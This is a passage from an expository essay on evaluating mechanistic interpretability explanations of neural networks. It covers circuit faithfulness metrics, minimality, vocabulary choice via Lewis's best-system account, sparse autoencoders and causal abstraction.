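The standard at least rules out some explanations. Checking regions one at a time works here because there are only six. But the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so a list of checks would soon contain more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights. Such an explanation could fail the standard even if it were perfectly accurate.

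### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to reduce the number of checks. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the accuracy found by sampling, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands the network, though with less confidence than in the first case.

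The third has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. ARC found readable roles for five of the neurons:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest one.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum.
- Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest.
- Neurons 6 and 1 do the same as neuron 7, except that neuron 6 leaves out the second most recent number when taking the maximum and neuron 1 leaves out the third most recent.

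Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task. (They all count zero as one of the numbers.) In the sequence 4, 9, 2, 7, the maximum is 9 unless you leave out the 9, which lowers it to 7. The drop shows where the largest number is and how large the second-largest is.

The other 11 neurons are hard to describe this way because most of them have many strong connections. Even the five descriptions are approximate, and ARC did not work out how the errors affect the final answer. The errors matter more for the more complicated neurons, much as small errors accumulated in the proofs about transformers.

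The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have about 19 times as many weights as this recurrent network, yet two sentences are enough to describe how they work. One likely reason is that the transformers compare all four numbers in a single step, whereas the recurrent network applies the same weights ten times, so an error in describing one step carries over into the next.

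ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more error than random sampling using the same amount of computation. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, a method has to do well on average over many copies of the network, each with noise added to its weights. ARC expects meeting this challenge to be easier than fully understanding the network, but would still consider it a major breakthrough.

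No published method seems to have met the challenge. In a comment under *AlgZoo*, one reader described the activity of four neurons with a simple formula that uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in their activity overall, and about 95% in some subsets. But it leaves out most of the other neurons, and the reader only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern.

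Another reader, Keane, looked at the whole network and found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged its accuracy. In Keane's account, the neurons' combined state moves along a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the angle it reaches encodes a position. A smaller adjustment separates cases where the largest number came first from those where the second-largest did. Keane later replaced the network's steps with a single linear calculation for each of the 90 pairs of positions the two largest numbers can occupy. This explains much about how the network works, but it has not yet produced an estimate of the network's accuracy.

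### A better network is not an explanation

ARC also used what it had learned to build networks by hand, and in all three cases the handmade network was more accurate than the trained one. The version for two numbers has ten weights, like the trained network, but each is 1 or −1. One neuron ends up holding x₁ − x₀ if that is positive, and the other holds x₀ − x₁ if that is positive, so the network checks which number is larger and is always right. For three numbers, the handmade network is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

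ARC built a network that takes ten numbers and computes, for each one, the maximum of the other nine. It is right 99% of the time. It has 22 neurons, more than the trained network, but its design is much easier to describe.

Each handmade network is a better account of the task than the trained network is, but it can be a badly inaccurate account of the trained network itself. ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handmade version, so there is little reason to think that the two work in the same way. "Always TRUE" failed as an explanation of Hilton's circuit for the same reason.

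Comparing outputs would not necessarily expose the problem. One network is right 99% of the time and the other 95.3%, so they must give the same answer on at least 94.3% of inputs. Most of this agreement only reflects that both networks are good at the task, so it is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful. The description "it finds the second-largest number" matches the network's output 95.3% of the time without describing its neurons.

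The trained network's mistakes are more informative. It is wrong on 4.7% of inputs, and the handmade network is right on most of these (at least 3.7% of all inputs). Making the handmade network more accurate would widen this gap. Keane found that the trained network is always right when all the numbers except the largest two are set to zero, so its mistakes depend on interference from the other eight. To explain its 95.3% accuracy, one would have to work out from the weights when that interference is strong enough to change the answer.

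## Do faithfulness scores pick out the right circuit?

Weighing a circuit's size against its faithfulness makes sense only if, between two circuits of the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score is the better explanation of the network. Several studies tested this assumption in 2026 and found that it often fails.

### Misranked pairs

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They gave each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score, F, is the negative of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the circuit's, so higher is better. Q is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the network, including the network's mistakes. They calculated F on 100 prompts and Q on 100 different ones.

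The researchers always measured Q by resampling, which means replacing the signals outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. They measured F this way too, but also tried replacing the signals with averages or zeros. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

They ran four automated discovery methods, 30 times each, on four previously studied tasks, including indirect object identification. With resampling for both scores, F misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. A coin toss would misrank about half, so F is informative but often wrong.

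These errors were usually small. On average, the circuit with the higher F had a Q only one or two percentage points lower. The test ran each circuit 300 times on most kinds of prompt (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals), so one percentage point is three answers.

F and Q can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives 0.45 and 0.55, and circuit B gives 0.85 and 0.15. A's divergence is 0.020 and B's is 0.255, so A has the higher F, although only B favors "Mary", as the network does. A is the better account by description length, because its probabilities are much closer to the network's. Some misranked pairs may therefore occur only because matching the network's probabilities and matching its answers are different goals.

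### Context distortion

The choice of replacement signals made a much larger difference. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits and randomly swapped some of their connections for others, keeping the size fixed. One task was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes the end year of an event. If the event began in 1732, for example, the last two digits must exceed 32. For this task, Q is the share of valid completions rather than agreement with the network. F misranked 4.4% of the pairs with resampling and 53.4% of the same pairs with zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F had a Q about 26 points lower on average.

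Geng and colleagues attribute this to context distortion. During a test, the components inside a circuit compute as usual, but some of their inputs come from replaced signals, so they work under conditions that may never occur in the intact network. Suppose one head adds 5 to a score on every prompt and a later head subtracts 5. A circuit that contains only the later head will be off by 5 if the test replaces the earlier head's signal with zero. If the test uses the signal from another prompt instead, that signal is still 5 and there is no error. A circuit can therefore get a high faithfulness score because the replacements barely affect it, even if it reproduces the network's normal behaviour badly.

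They tested this explanation on 100 pairs that F had misranked on both sets of prompts and whose circuits differed in Q by at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the network's original signals outside them. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on the held-out prompts. This worked for 96 pairs. For 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of signals was enough, and these were often the missing inputs to a single component.

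This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that restoring signals makes rankings more accurate in general, because all 100 pairs started out in the wrong order and any reversal counted as a repair. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new score, since the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

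A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test keeps. A researcher can keep only the connections that the search selected, or every outgoing connection of the selected components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second, looser test can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results under several ablation methods because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

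### What agreement with the network leaves out

Q is also limited, because it is a behavioural score and measuring it requires ablation too. The 53.4% figure shows that rankings based on zero ablation disagree with rankings based on resampling, but this counts against zero ablation only if resampling is the better standard. The experiment relies on this assumption without testing it, though it is plausible because the network produces each resampled signal on some prompt.

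A high Q also does not show that a circuit is the mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. They tested ten small, partly synthetic networks whose mechanisms are known. In one, the known circuit agreed with the network on 97.8% of answers. Thirty circuits of the same size averaged 100%, so anyone choosing by Q would have rejected the known mechanism. Those thirty came from EAP-IG, a common search method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters.

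Average agreement can also hide a failure to explain the network's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object prompts and compared only the scores it gave the two names. It scored the wrong name higher on 884 prompts. A rule that always gives the right name would therefore agree with the network 99.1% of the time without explaining any of its errors.

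Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit comes close to doing that. With averages as replacements, it scored 0.956 for faithfulness and agreed with the network on 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the network's errors. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors. Networks tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the result, which might account for some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close, and the gap remained.

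They then searched for the missing pieces and added 63 head outputs at particular positions to the original 26. On 26,000 new prompts, the network made 225 errors. The original circuit reproduced 32 of them, and the larger circuit reproduced 169. Agreement with the network on the other prompts was slightly lower for the larger circuit, at 98.9% compared with 99.3%.

Many of the newly reproduced errors depended on the object being given. When the researchers replaced the added heads' information about the object with information from the same sentence but with "snack" as the object, 107 of the 137 errors became correct answers. Part of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the network away from the repeated name. This might help explain GPT-2 small's trouble with "the keys".

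Counting bits favors the original circuit over the larger one. The larger circuit disagrees with the network on 332 of the 26,000 prompts, and the original disagrees on 363. Listing the disagreements takes about 190 fewer bits for the larger circuit, but specifying which 63 of the 3,574 candidates were added takes about 450. The additions would not reduce the total until the test had roughly 60,000 prompts. Someone investigating the network's errors would want to know about these additions, but explaining rare failures does little to improve a score that counts every prompt equally.

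### How much faithfulness to demand

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure faithfulness, researchers would still have to decide how faithful a circuit must be. That decision can change which of two networks appears simpler.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion additional tokens. One copy received ordinary training and another received adversarial training. In adversarial training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the inputs to maximize the network's errors, so that the network learns to withstand them. Both copies still chose the right name on more than 99% of indirect-object prompts.

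Elimadi then ranked the 32,491 connections in each network with EAP-IG and kept the top 1, 2, 4 and so on until the circuit was faithful enough. These are the numbers of connections needed:

| Faithfulness required | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% faithfulness, the standard network seems to have the simpler mechanism. The two networks tie at 80% and 85%, and at 95% the standard network needs eight times as many connections. The claim that one of them has "the simpler mechanism" is therefore incomplete without specifying how faithful the circuit must be. In Lewis's terms, this is an unkind case. Elimadi regards circuits below 85% as too unfaithful to count, which removes the reversal at 70% but leaves the tie at 85% and the large gap at 95%.

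The standard network's faithfulness reaches 87% with 1,000 connections, but only 91% with 8,000. It reaches 98% with 16,000, about half of all the connections in the network. A natural interpretation is that a fairly small group of connections produces most of the network's behavior and a great many others each contribute a little. If so, whether the network's mechanism is simple depends on whether those small contributions are part of the mechanism or part of the residual.

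The exact ratios are uncertain. The sizes tested jump from 512 to 1,000 to 2,000, so a tie in the table may hide a real difference. Adding connections can also lower the score. The adversarially trained network scored 97% with 2,000 connections, 92% with 4,000 and 98% with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, that network would need 8,000 connections, half as many as the standard network instead of an eighth. The search may also have missed smaller circuits. Still, the advantage at 90% and 95% recurred in the three other adversarially trained versions that passed Elimadi's checks, and in a pair trained on different text.

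### From one phrasing to another

A faithfulness score measures how a circuit performs on the test prompts. If the circuit captures how the network does the task, it should also work on differently worded prompts for the same task.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task, using four tasks and three language models. They wrote 32 variants by changing the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter, then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. A circuit counted as transferring if it did about as well on the new variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

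The failures could be large. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what a particular box contains. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found using questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The totals mostly describe this one task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Among the other tasks, all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 pairs for indirect objects did. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one circuit may contain everything the other needs, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts.

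A circuit can also score well on a mixture of prompts because it combines several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher could not have told from these two good scores that it contained more than one mechanism. Circuits found on either task alone scored close to or below zero on the other. In the combined circuit, 15% of the connections belonged only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 28% to both.

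Other researchers have compared which connections the circuits contain. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 small's circuits for matching verbs to their subjects fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that in models that rate text, rewording the instructions changed the circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of prompts did, but renaming the labelled fields in the prompt changed it more.

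However, low overlap alone is weak evidence that the network works differently, because dissimilar circuits sometimes do equally well on each other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this when they varied word frequency in a copying task. Testing directly whether a circuit transfers is more informative, and some circuits pass. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a subject–verb circuit scored 83% on its original template and between 81% and 88% on altered versions, except when an adverb was added just before the verb.

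### Guarantees about the data

Some researchers have responded to these problems by looking for circuits with mathematical guarantees. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) wanted a circuit that would stay the same if the examples used to find it changed slightly. Their method deletes examples at random, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection only if nearly every run selects it.

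If p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree, each firm decision to include or exclude a connection is guaranteed to survive

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p

changes to the examples, rounded down, with 99.9% confidence. A change means adding, removing or replacing one example. With the usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion, and Anani and colleagues reached guarantees of up to 59 changes.

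On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits also had fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits: 58% fewer for indirect objects, 38% fewer for a harder version of that task and 75% fewer for Greater-Than, with no loss of accuracy. On prompts that differed from those used in the search, the reductions were 40%, 2% and 80%. This suggests that many connections in ordinary circuits are there only because of the particular examples chosen.

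The guarantee covers which connections the method selects, but not whether the resulting circuit behaves like the network. The accuracy figures don't show this either, because they measure correct answers rather than agreement with the network. On one set of difficult photographs, an image network was right 7% of the time and its certified circuits were right 94% of the time, so the circuits must have disagreed with the network on at least about 87% of the photographs. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

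### Proofs of faithfulness

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network and use a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a region. One guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's for every image within a small distance of the given ones. Another is that, for the given images, the circuit stays within the tolerance whatever values the signals outside it take, as long as the network could produce those values on inputs from a chosen region. This second guarantee directly addresses context distortion, though only for replacements within that range.

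In a network that classifies handwritten digits, ordinary circuits, found by a search that checked only sampled images, stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in just 19.2% of tests. The provable circuits did so in every test and were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons compared with 12.6. But each one took about ten minutes to find, instead of less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean at least four things. Their example is a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts and outputs 1 if an odd number of those parts output 1. Part v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ both output x₁, v₄ and v₅ both output 1 only when the inputs differ, and v₆ always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

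| Grade of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part makes the circuit unfaithful | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part does | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts does | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

Removing v₂ and v₃ together from the locally minimal circuit leaves v₁, which is still faithful. A search that removes one part at a time would miss this. Stronger grades of minimality usually take more tests of faithfulness to reach. For GPT-2 small, which has roughly 32,000 connections, quasi-minimality takes about 15 tests, while local minimality could take about a billion.

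If adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, trying to remove each part once is enough to reach subset-minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a circuit that meets both of their guarantees still meets both after parts are added. A circuit that passes on an ordinary faithfulness score may fail after parts are added. In Elimadi's adversarially trained network, with a threshold of 95%, a circuit of 2,000 connections passed, but the circuit of 4,000 that contained it failed.

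So far, these proofs cover only small image networks, because verifiers can't handle large language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that such methods certify behaviour but do not identify a unique true circuit. In the toy network, v₁ alone and the pair v₂ and v₄ both give the right output for every input, so either could be proved faithful.

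## Simple in which vocabulary?

The description of Wang and colleagues' circuit is short because researchers already have the term "attention head". Describing its 26 heads one number at a time would mean listing about 5 million weights. The length of any description depends on which terms are treated as basic, so changing those terms can make the same rule longer or shorter. Lewis addressed the same problem for laws of nature in 1983.

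### One axiom for everything

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone first examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Bleen" is the reverse. "All emeralds are green" is a short sentence in English, but in a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", it becomes "all emeralds are grue if first examined before the date and bleen otherwise". Backmann and Reutlinger, in *Better Best Systems*, use this example to explain why people must agree on a language before they can compare the simplicity of two systems.

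Lewis's own example is more extreme. Let F be a predicate that is true of everything in our world and of nothing in any world that differs from ours. The axiom

∀x Fx

or "everything is F", is about as simple as an axiom can be. It is also as strong as possible, because it rules out every world except ours. Simplicity and strength no longer compete, so this system wins. But every truth about our world holds wherever the axiom holds, so every truth becomes a law, including the one about gold spheres.

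Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, repeats David Armstrong's point that strength, like simplicity, depends on vocabulary. The point is a reply to the objection that "everything is F" gives nobody any information about atoms or planets. Anyone who asks for information about atoms has already decided which terms matter.

The same trick works for networks. We can call a network G if it computes exactly what GPT-2 small computes. "This network is G" is a short and perfectly faithful explanation of GPT-2 small. When the weights were packed into a single number, w, we could at least count its digits, but here the detail is in the meaning of "G", so counting symbols doesn't reveal it.

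### Natural properties

Lewis's remedy was to allow only axioms whose words refer to perfectly natural properties. These are the fundamental properties, such as mass and charge, whose distribution fixes all the other facts. F and grue are not among them. A system can still refer to other properties by defining them in these words, but the definitions make it longer. Sider's example is Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. If position and time are fundamental but acceleration is not, the best system must replace "acceleration" with the second derivative of position, which makes the law only slightly longer.

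Many useful terms have no such short definition. Callender and Cohen (2010), in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood*, discuss Malthus's law of population growth,

P(t) = P₀e^(rt)

where P₀ is the initial number of, say, rabbits, r is the growth rate and t is the time. If r is 0.1 per year, the population doubles about every seven years. To state this law in the terms of fundamental physics, one would have to replace "rabbit" with a list of all the arrangements of particles that make up a rabbit. The law would then be far too long for the best system.

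Explanations of networks have the same difficulty. The forward pass consists of operations on weights and activations, so these are the obvious candidates for a network's natural properties. But "the name that occurs twice" has no short definition in terms of weights and activations, so a strict version of Lewis's remedy would exclude nearly every explanation a person could follow. It isn't even clear which activations should count as natural. A researcher can rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the outputs, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original axes.

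### A best system for each science

Callender and Cohen, and independently Schrenk, do without natural properties. They fix a vocabulary for each science and compare only systems written in that vocabulary. On this "better best system account", a statement is a law of ecology if it belongs to the best system in ecologists' terms. Malthus's law competes only with other statements about populations, and words like "rabbit" don't have to be translated into a more basic vocabulary. "Everything is F" is still a law relative to a vocabulary whose only word is F, but no science uses that vocabulary.

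People choose the vocabulary but not the resulting laws. Schrenk points out that nature determines which patterns a given vocabulary can express. Some vocabularies express no patterns and so have no best system. Similarly, a researcher can choose to describe GPT-2 small in terms of heads, but the network determines which short rules about heads are accurate.

Backmann and Reutlinger argue that the account is at best incomplete, because it assumes that the laws of the special sciences are true. According to the law of demand, the price of a product rises when demand rises and supply stays the same, but a government may hold the price down. The law is therefore false unless it is hedged, and a hedge may make it empty, which is Lange's dilemma again. Backmann and Reutlinger doubt that Schrenk's lists of exceptions solve this. They also object that most laws outside fundamental physics are idealisations,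 which do not belong in a system of true statements. Both objections concern truth more than vocabulary, and they are much weaker against a version of the account that tolerates errors and counts them, which circuits need anyway.

### Sider's defence of naturalness

Sider's main objection is that making laws relative to a vocabulary makes too much else relative, because causation and claims about what would have happened are closely tied to laws. Every truth is a law relative to F alone, while there are no laws, and so no causes, relative to an empty vocabulary. Sider finds it hard to accept that someone's hunger causes them to eat only relative to a choice of words.

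This matters less for networks. The choice of vocabulary affects which rules are short, but it doesn't change how the network responds to an intervention. If a researcher replaces an activation, the forward pass determines what happens next.

Barry Loewer, another philosopher, has suggested letting vocabularies compete along with the systems written in them. Sider replies that one can reinterpret the words of almost any serious system so that its sentences are true only in our world. The sentences look the same, so they are just as simple, but they are now as strong as possible. The reinterpreted system therefore beats the original.

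To prevent this, one could measure a system's strength by what it implies about familiar things such as planets and pendulums. But fundamental physics has no term for pendulums, so the system needs bridge laws that connect its terms to them. If bridge laws don't count against the system's simplicity, someone can write every fact about pendulums into them, and the system will count as strong even if the theory itself contributes nothing.

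If Sider had to give up naturalness, he would define the laws as the best system stated in terms of a plain list of properties, such as mass, charge and spin. He objects that nothing explains why these properties are on the list. Most circuit studies rely on such a list. They use attention heads and MLPs because these are convenient, but as Khadka noted, heads and MLPs may not be the natural parts.

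### Charging for the translation

Wheeler thinks algorithmic information theory can compare vocabularies without appealing to naturalness. He measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data. Changing the machine or programming language alters this length by at most a constant, c, by the invariance theorem mentioned earlier.

Whether c matters depends on the length of the description. If c is 5,000 bits, it is about 1/800,000 the size of GPT-2 small's weights, so the choice of machine hardly affects the length of a full copy. But it can determine which of two explanations is shorter when each takes only a few hundred bits. Wheeler agrees that the theorem isn't enough by itself, because c can be as large as one likes. On a machine with F built in, "everything is F" needs only a very short program.

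Wheeler therefore adds the length of the translation to the length of a rival theory. Suppose scientists A and B have theories of lengths T_A and T_B, and a program of length P translates B's language into A's. Scientist A should switch to B's theory if T_B + P is less than T_A. According to Wheeler, "everything is F" isn't a serious candidate because nobody can write the translation program. For a network, someone can write it, and translating "this network is G" requires the weights, which take about 4 billion bits. The test therefore works better for networks than for physics.

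The test doesn't always produce a winner. If T_A is 300 bits, T_B is 250 and translation takes 100 bits in either direction, A would need 350 bits to use B's theory and B would need 400 to use A's, so each scientist keeps their own. However, A has to add the translation only once, so a new vocabulary that isn't worth adopting for one explanation can be worthwhile for many. If B's vocabulary also made ten other explanations 50 bits shorter each, A would save 550 bits in total by adding a 100-bit translation.

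### Neurons, heads, features and weights

Besides attention heads, researchers describe networks in terms of neurons, features and parameter components. A neuron is a single number inside an MLP. A feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers. Parameter components are pieces that add up to the network's full weights, and researchers look for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any one input.

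Each of these units makes different rules short. "This head copies the name it attends to" is one rule about a head, but it becomes a separate rule for every name when written in terms of features that each stand for one name. A feature for Arabic text is a single item in a list of features, while specifying its direction in a residual stream as wide as GPT-2 small's takes 768 numbers. If a computation is spread over three heads, a researcher may need several rules about heads to describe it, but only one about a parameter component that includes the relevant part of each head.

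Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network. Its encoder converts the activations x into a list of feature strengths fᵢ, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for active features, based on their total strength because that is easier to minimise than their number. The constant λ sets the price. Suppose that 5 active features leave an error of 10, that 20 leave an error of 4, and that 80 leave an error of 3. If each active feature costs p, the totals are

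10 + 5p, 4 + 20p and 3 + 80p.

The 20-feature version wins when p is between about 0.017 and 0.4. This is the same kind of choice as choosing between rules with more or fewer exceptions.

The penalty counts the features in use, but not the size of the dictionary. Suppose a network combines three colours with three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a red circle with two of them, "red" and "circle". A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty is lower with nine features, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Counting bits removes this advantage, because picking one of three colours and one of three shapes takes 3.17 bits, the same as picking one of nine combinations. The dictionaries still differ in size, with six entries and nine. With ten colours and ten shapes, they would have 20 and 100. A dictionary could even have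 an entry for every activation in the data. Each description would then have no error and use only one feature, for the same reason that "everything is F" is short.

Real dictionaries are large enough for this to matter. A sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for one point in GPT-2 small's residual stream has about 38 million weights, or 30% as many as the whole network. An explanation that mentions two of its features is short only for someone who already has the dictionary.

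### Do networks compute with readable features?

There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. A much stronger claim is that directions represent everything a network uses, and that each direction has one meaning people can recognise. Finding more readable features supports the first claim but does little to support the stronger one.

Some steps in a computation may have no meaning outside it. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times keeps a count of the repetitions, which corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a neural network contained such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably not work out what it is.

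A network may also be able to do something without representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system tends to behave. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of positions. The program stores the move but may not store the reason in any single place.

It is also unclear what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be a single feature or a group of features for different breeds, and a larger dictionary may split the single feature into several without revealing anything new about the network. Some information may not lie along directions either. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites increasing evidence that networks encode some concepts in more complicated ways.

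Readable features are therefore one possible vocabulary, and researchers have to show in each case that the network's computation is simple in those terms.

### Causal abstraction

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a particular computation. An early answer was that each state of the system must correspond to a state of the computation, with matching steps from one state to the next. Critics argued that this is far too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a stricter standard, causal abstraction, which requires interventions to match as well:

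τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as intervening on the algorithm directly.

Sutter and colleagues tested a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects. It checks whether the names come in the order ABBA, as in "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", or ABAB. It answers with the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. If a researcher replaces the value "ABBA" in this example with "ABAB" from another sentence, the algorithm answers "Kristi" instead of "Juana". The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the part of the network's activations that supposedly holds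 the order. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

To do this, the researcher must specify which part of the activations holds the order. An alignment map is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of new variables. The researcher swaps one of these variables, then converts the result back into activations. The map can leave the neurons as they are, rotate the axes so that the new variables are directions, or do something more complicated.

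Changing the variables can change which interventions are simple. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. B₁ records whether the first two inputs match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the output records whether B₁ and B₂ match. One can also describe the circuit with D₁, which equals B₁, and D₂, which records whether B₁ and B₂ match. B₂ is then a compound variable that records whether D₁ and D₂ match. As with green and grue, either pair of variables can be defined in terms of the other. But setting B₂ to a fixed value is a simple intervention in the first description and a more complicated one in the second.

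### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved that the test is trivial if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map matches them perfectly, given a few fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output. Roughly, a complex enough map can recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables from it, and convert any swap into activations that produce the required answer.

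The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues also matched algorithms to networks that don't solve it. They used several Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a complex map, the algorithm for identifying indirect objects matched models with random weights on 100% of swaps. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

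A perfect score can therefore reveal nothing about what the network has learned. The cause is the same as with Sider's free bridge laws. The map connects the algorithm's terms to the network's, and if its length doesn't count, it can contain most of the explanation. In bits, the full length is

L(algorithm) + L(map) + L(errors)

where the last term covers the swaps on which the network and the algorithm disagree. With an untrained network, the map has to supply the solution to the task, so it should be long. With a trained network it can be shorter, because the network has already done much of the work. The results fit this. As training continued, maps with only one or two layers eventually reached perfect accuracy, while linear maps came close only for the fully trained model.

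Testing a map on new cases can show that its description is long, even if nobody can count the bits. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that works only for the names in its training data needs more detail for every new name, so its description grows with the data.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Measuring both in bits puts them on the same scale, but the number of bits still depends on the code, much as surprise accounting depends on its reference class. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is an independent reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly.

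Even a simple map can produce a false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets more than 99% of these sums right. The paper's algorithm includes a variable for carrying a one. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so giving the first sum the second one's carry value should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not make the network do this reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates could, even though the adjustment adds only four numbers to the map.

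The match was misleading because the map had joined two perpendicular directions. Along the first, the activations for sums with a carry were separate from those for sums without one. Moving the activations along the second changed the answer by 10. Swapping the carry therefore also moved the activations along the second direction. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They used the same kind of map on Pythia-1B to make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

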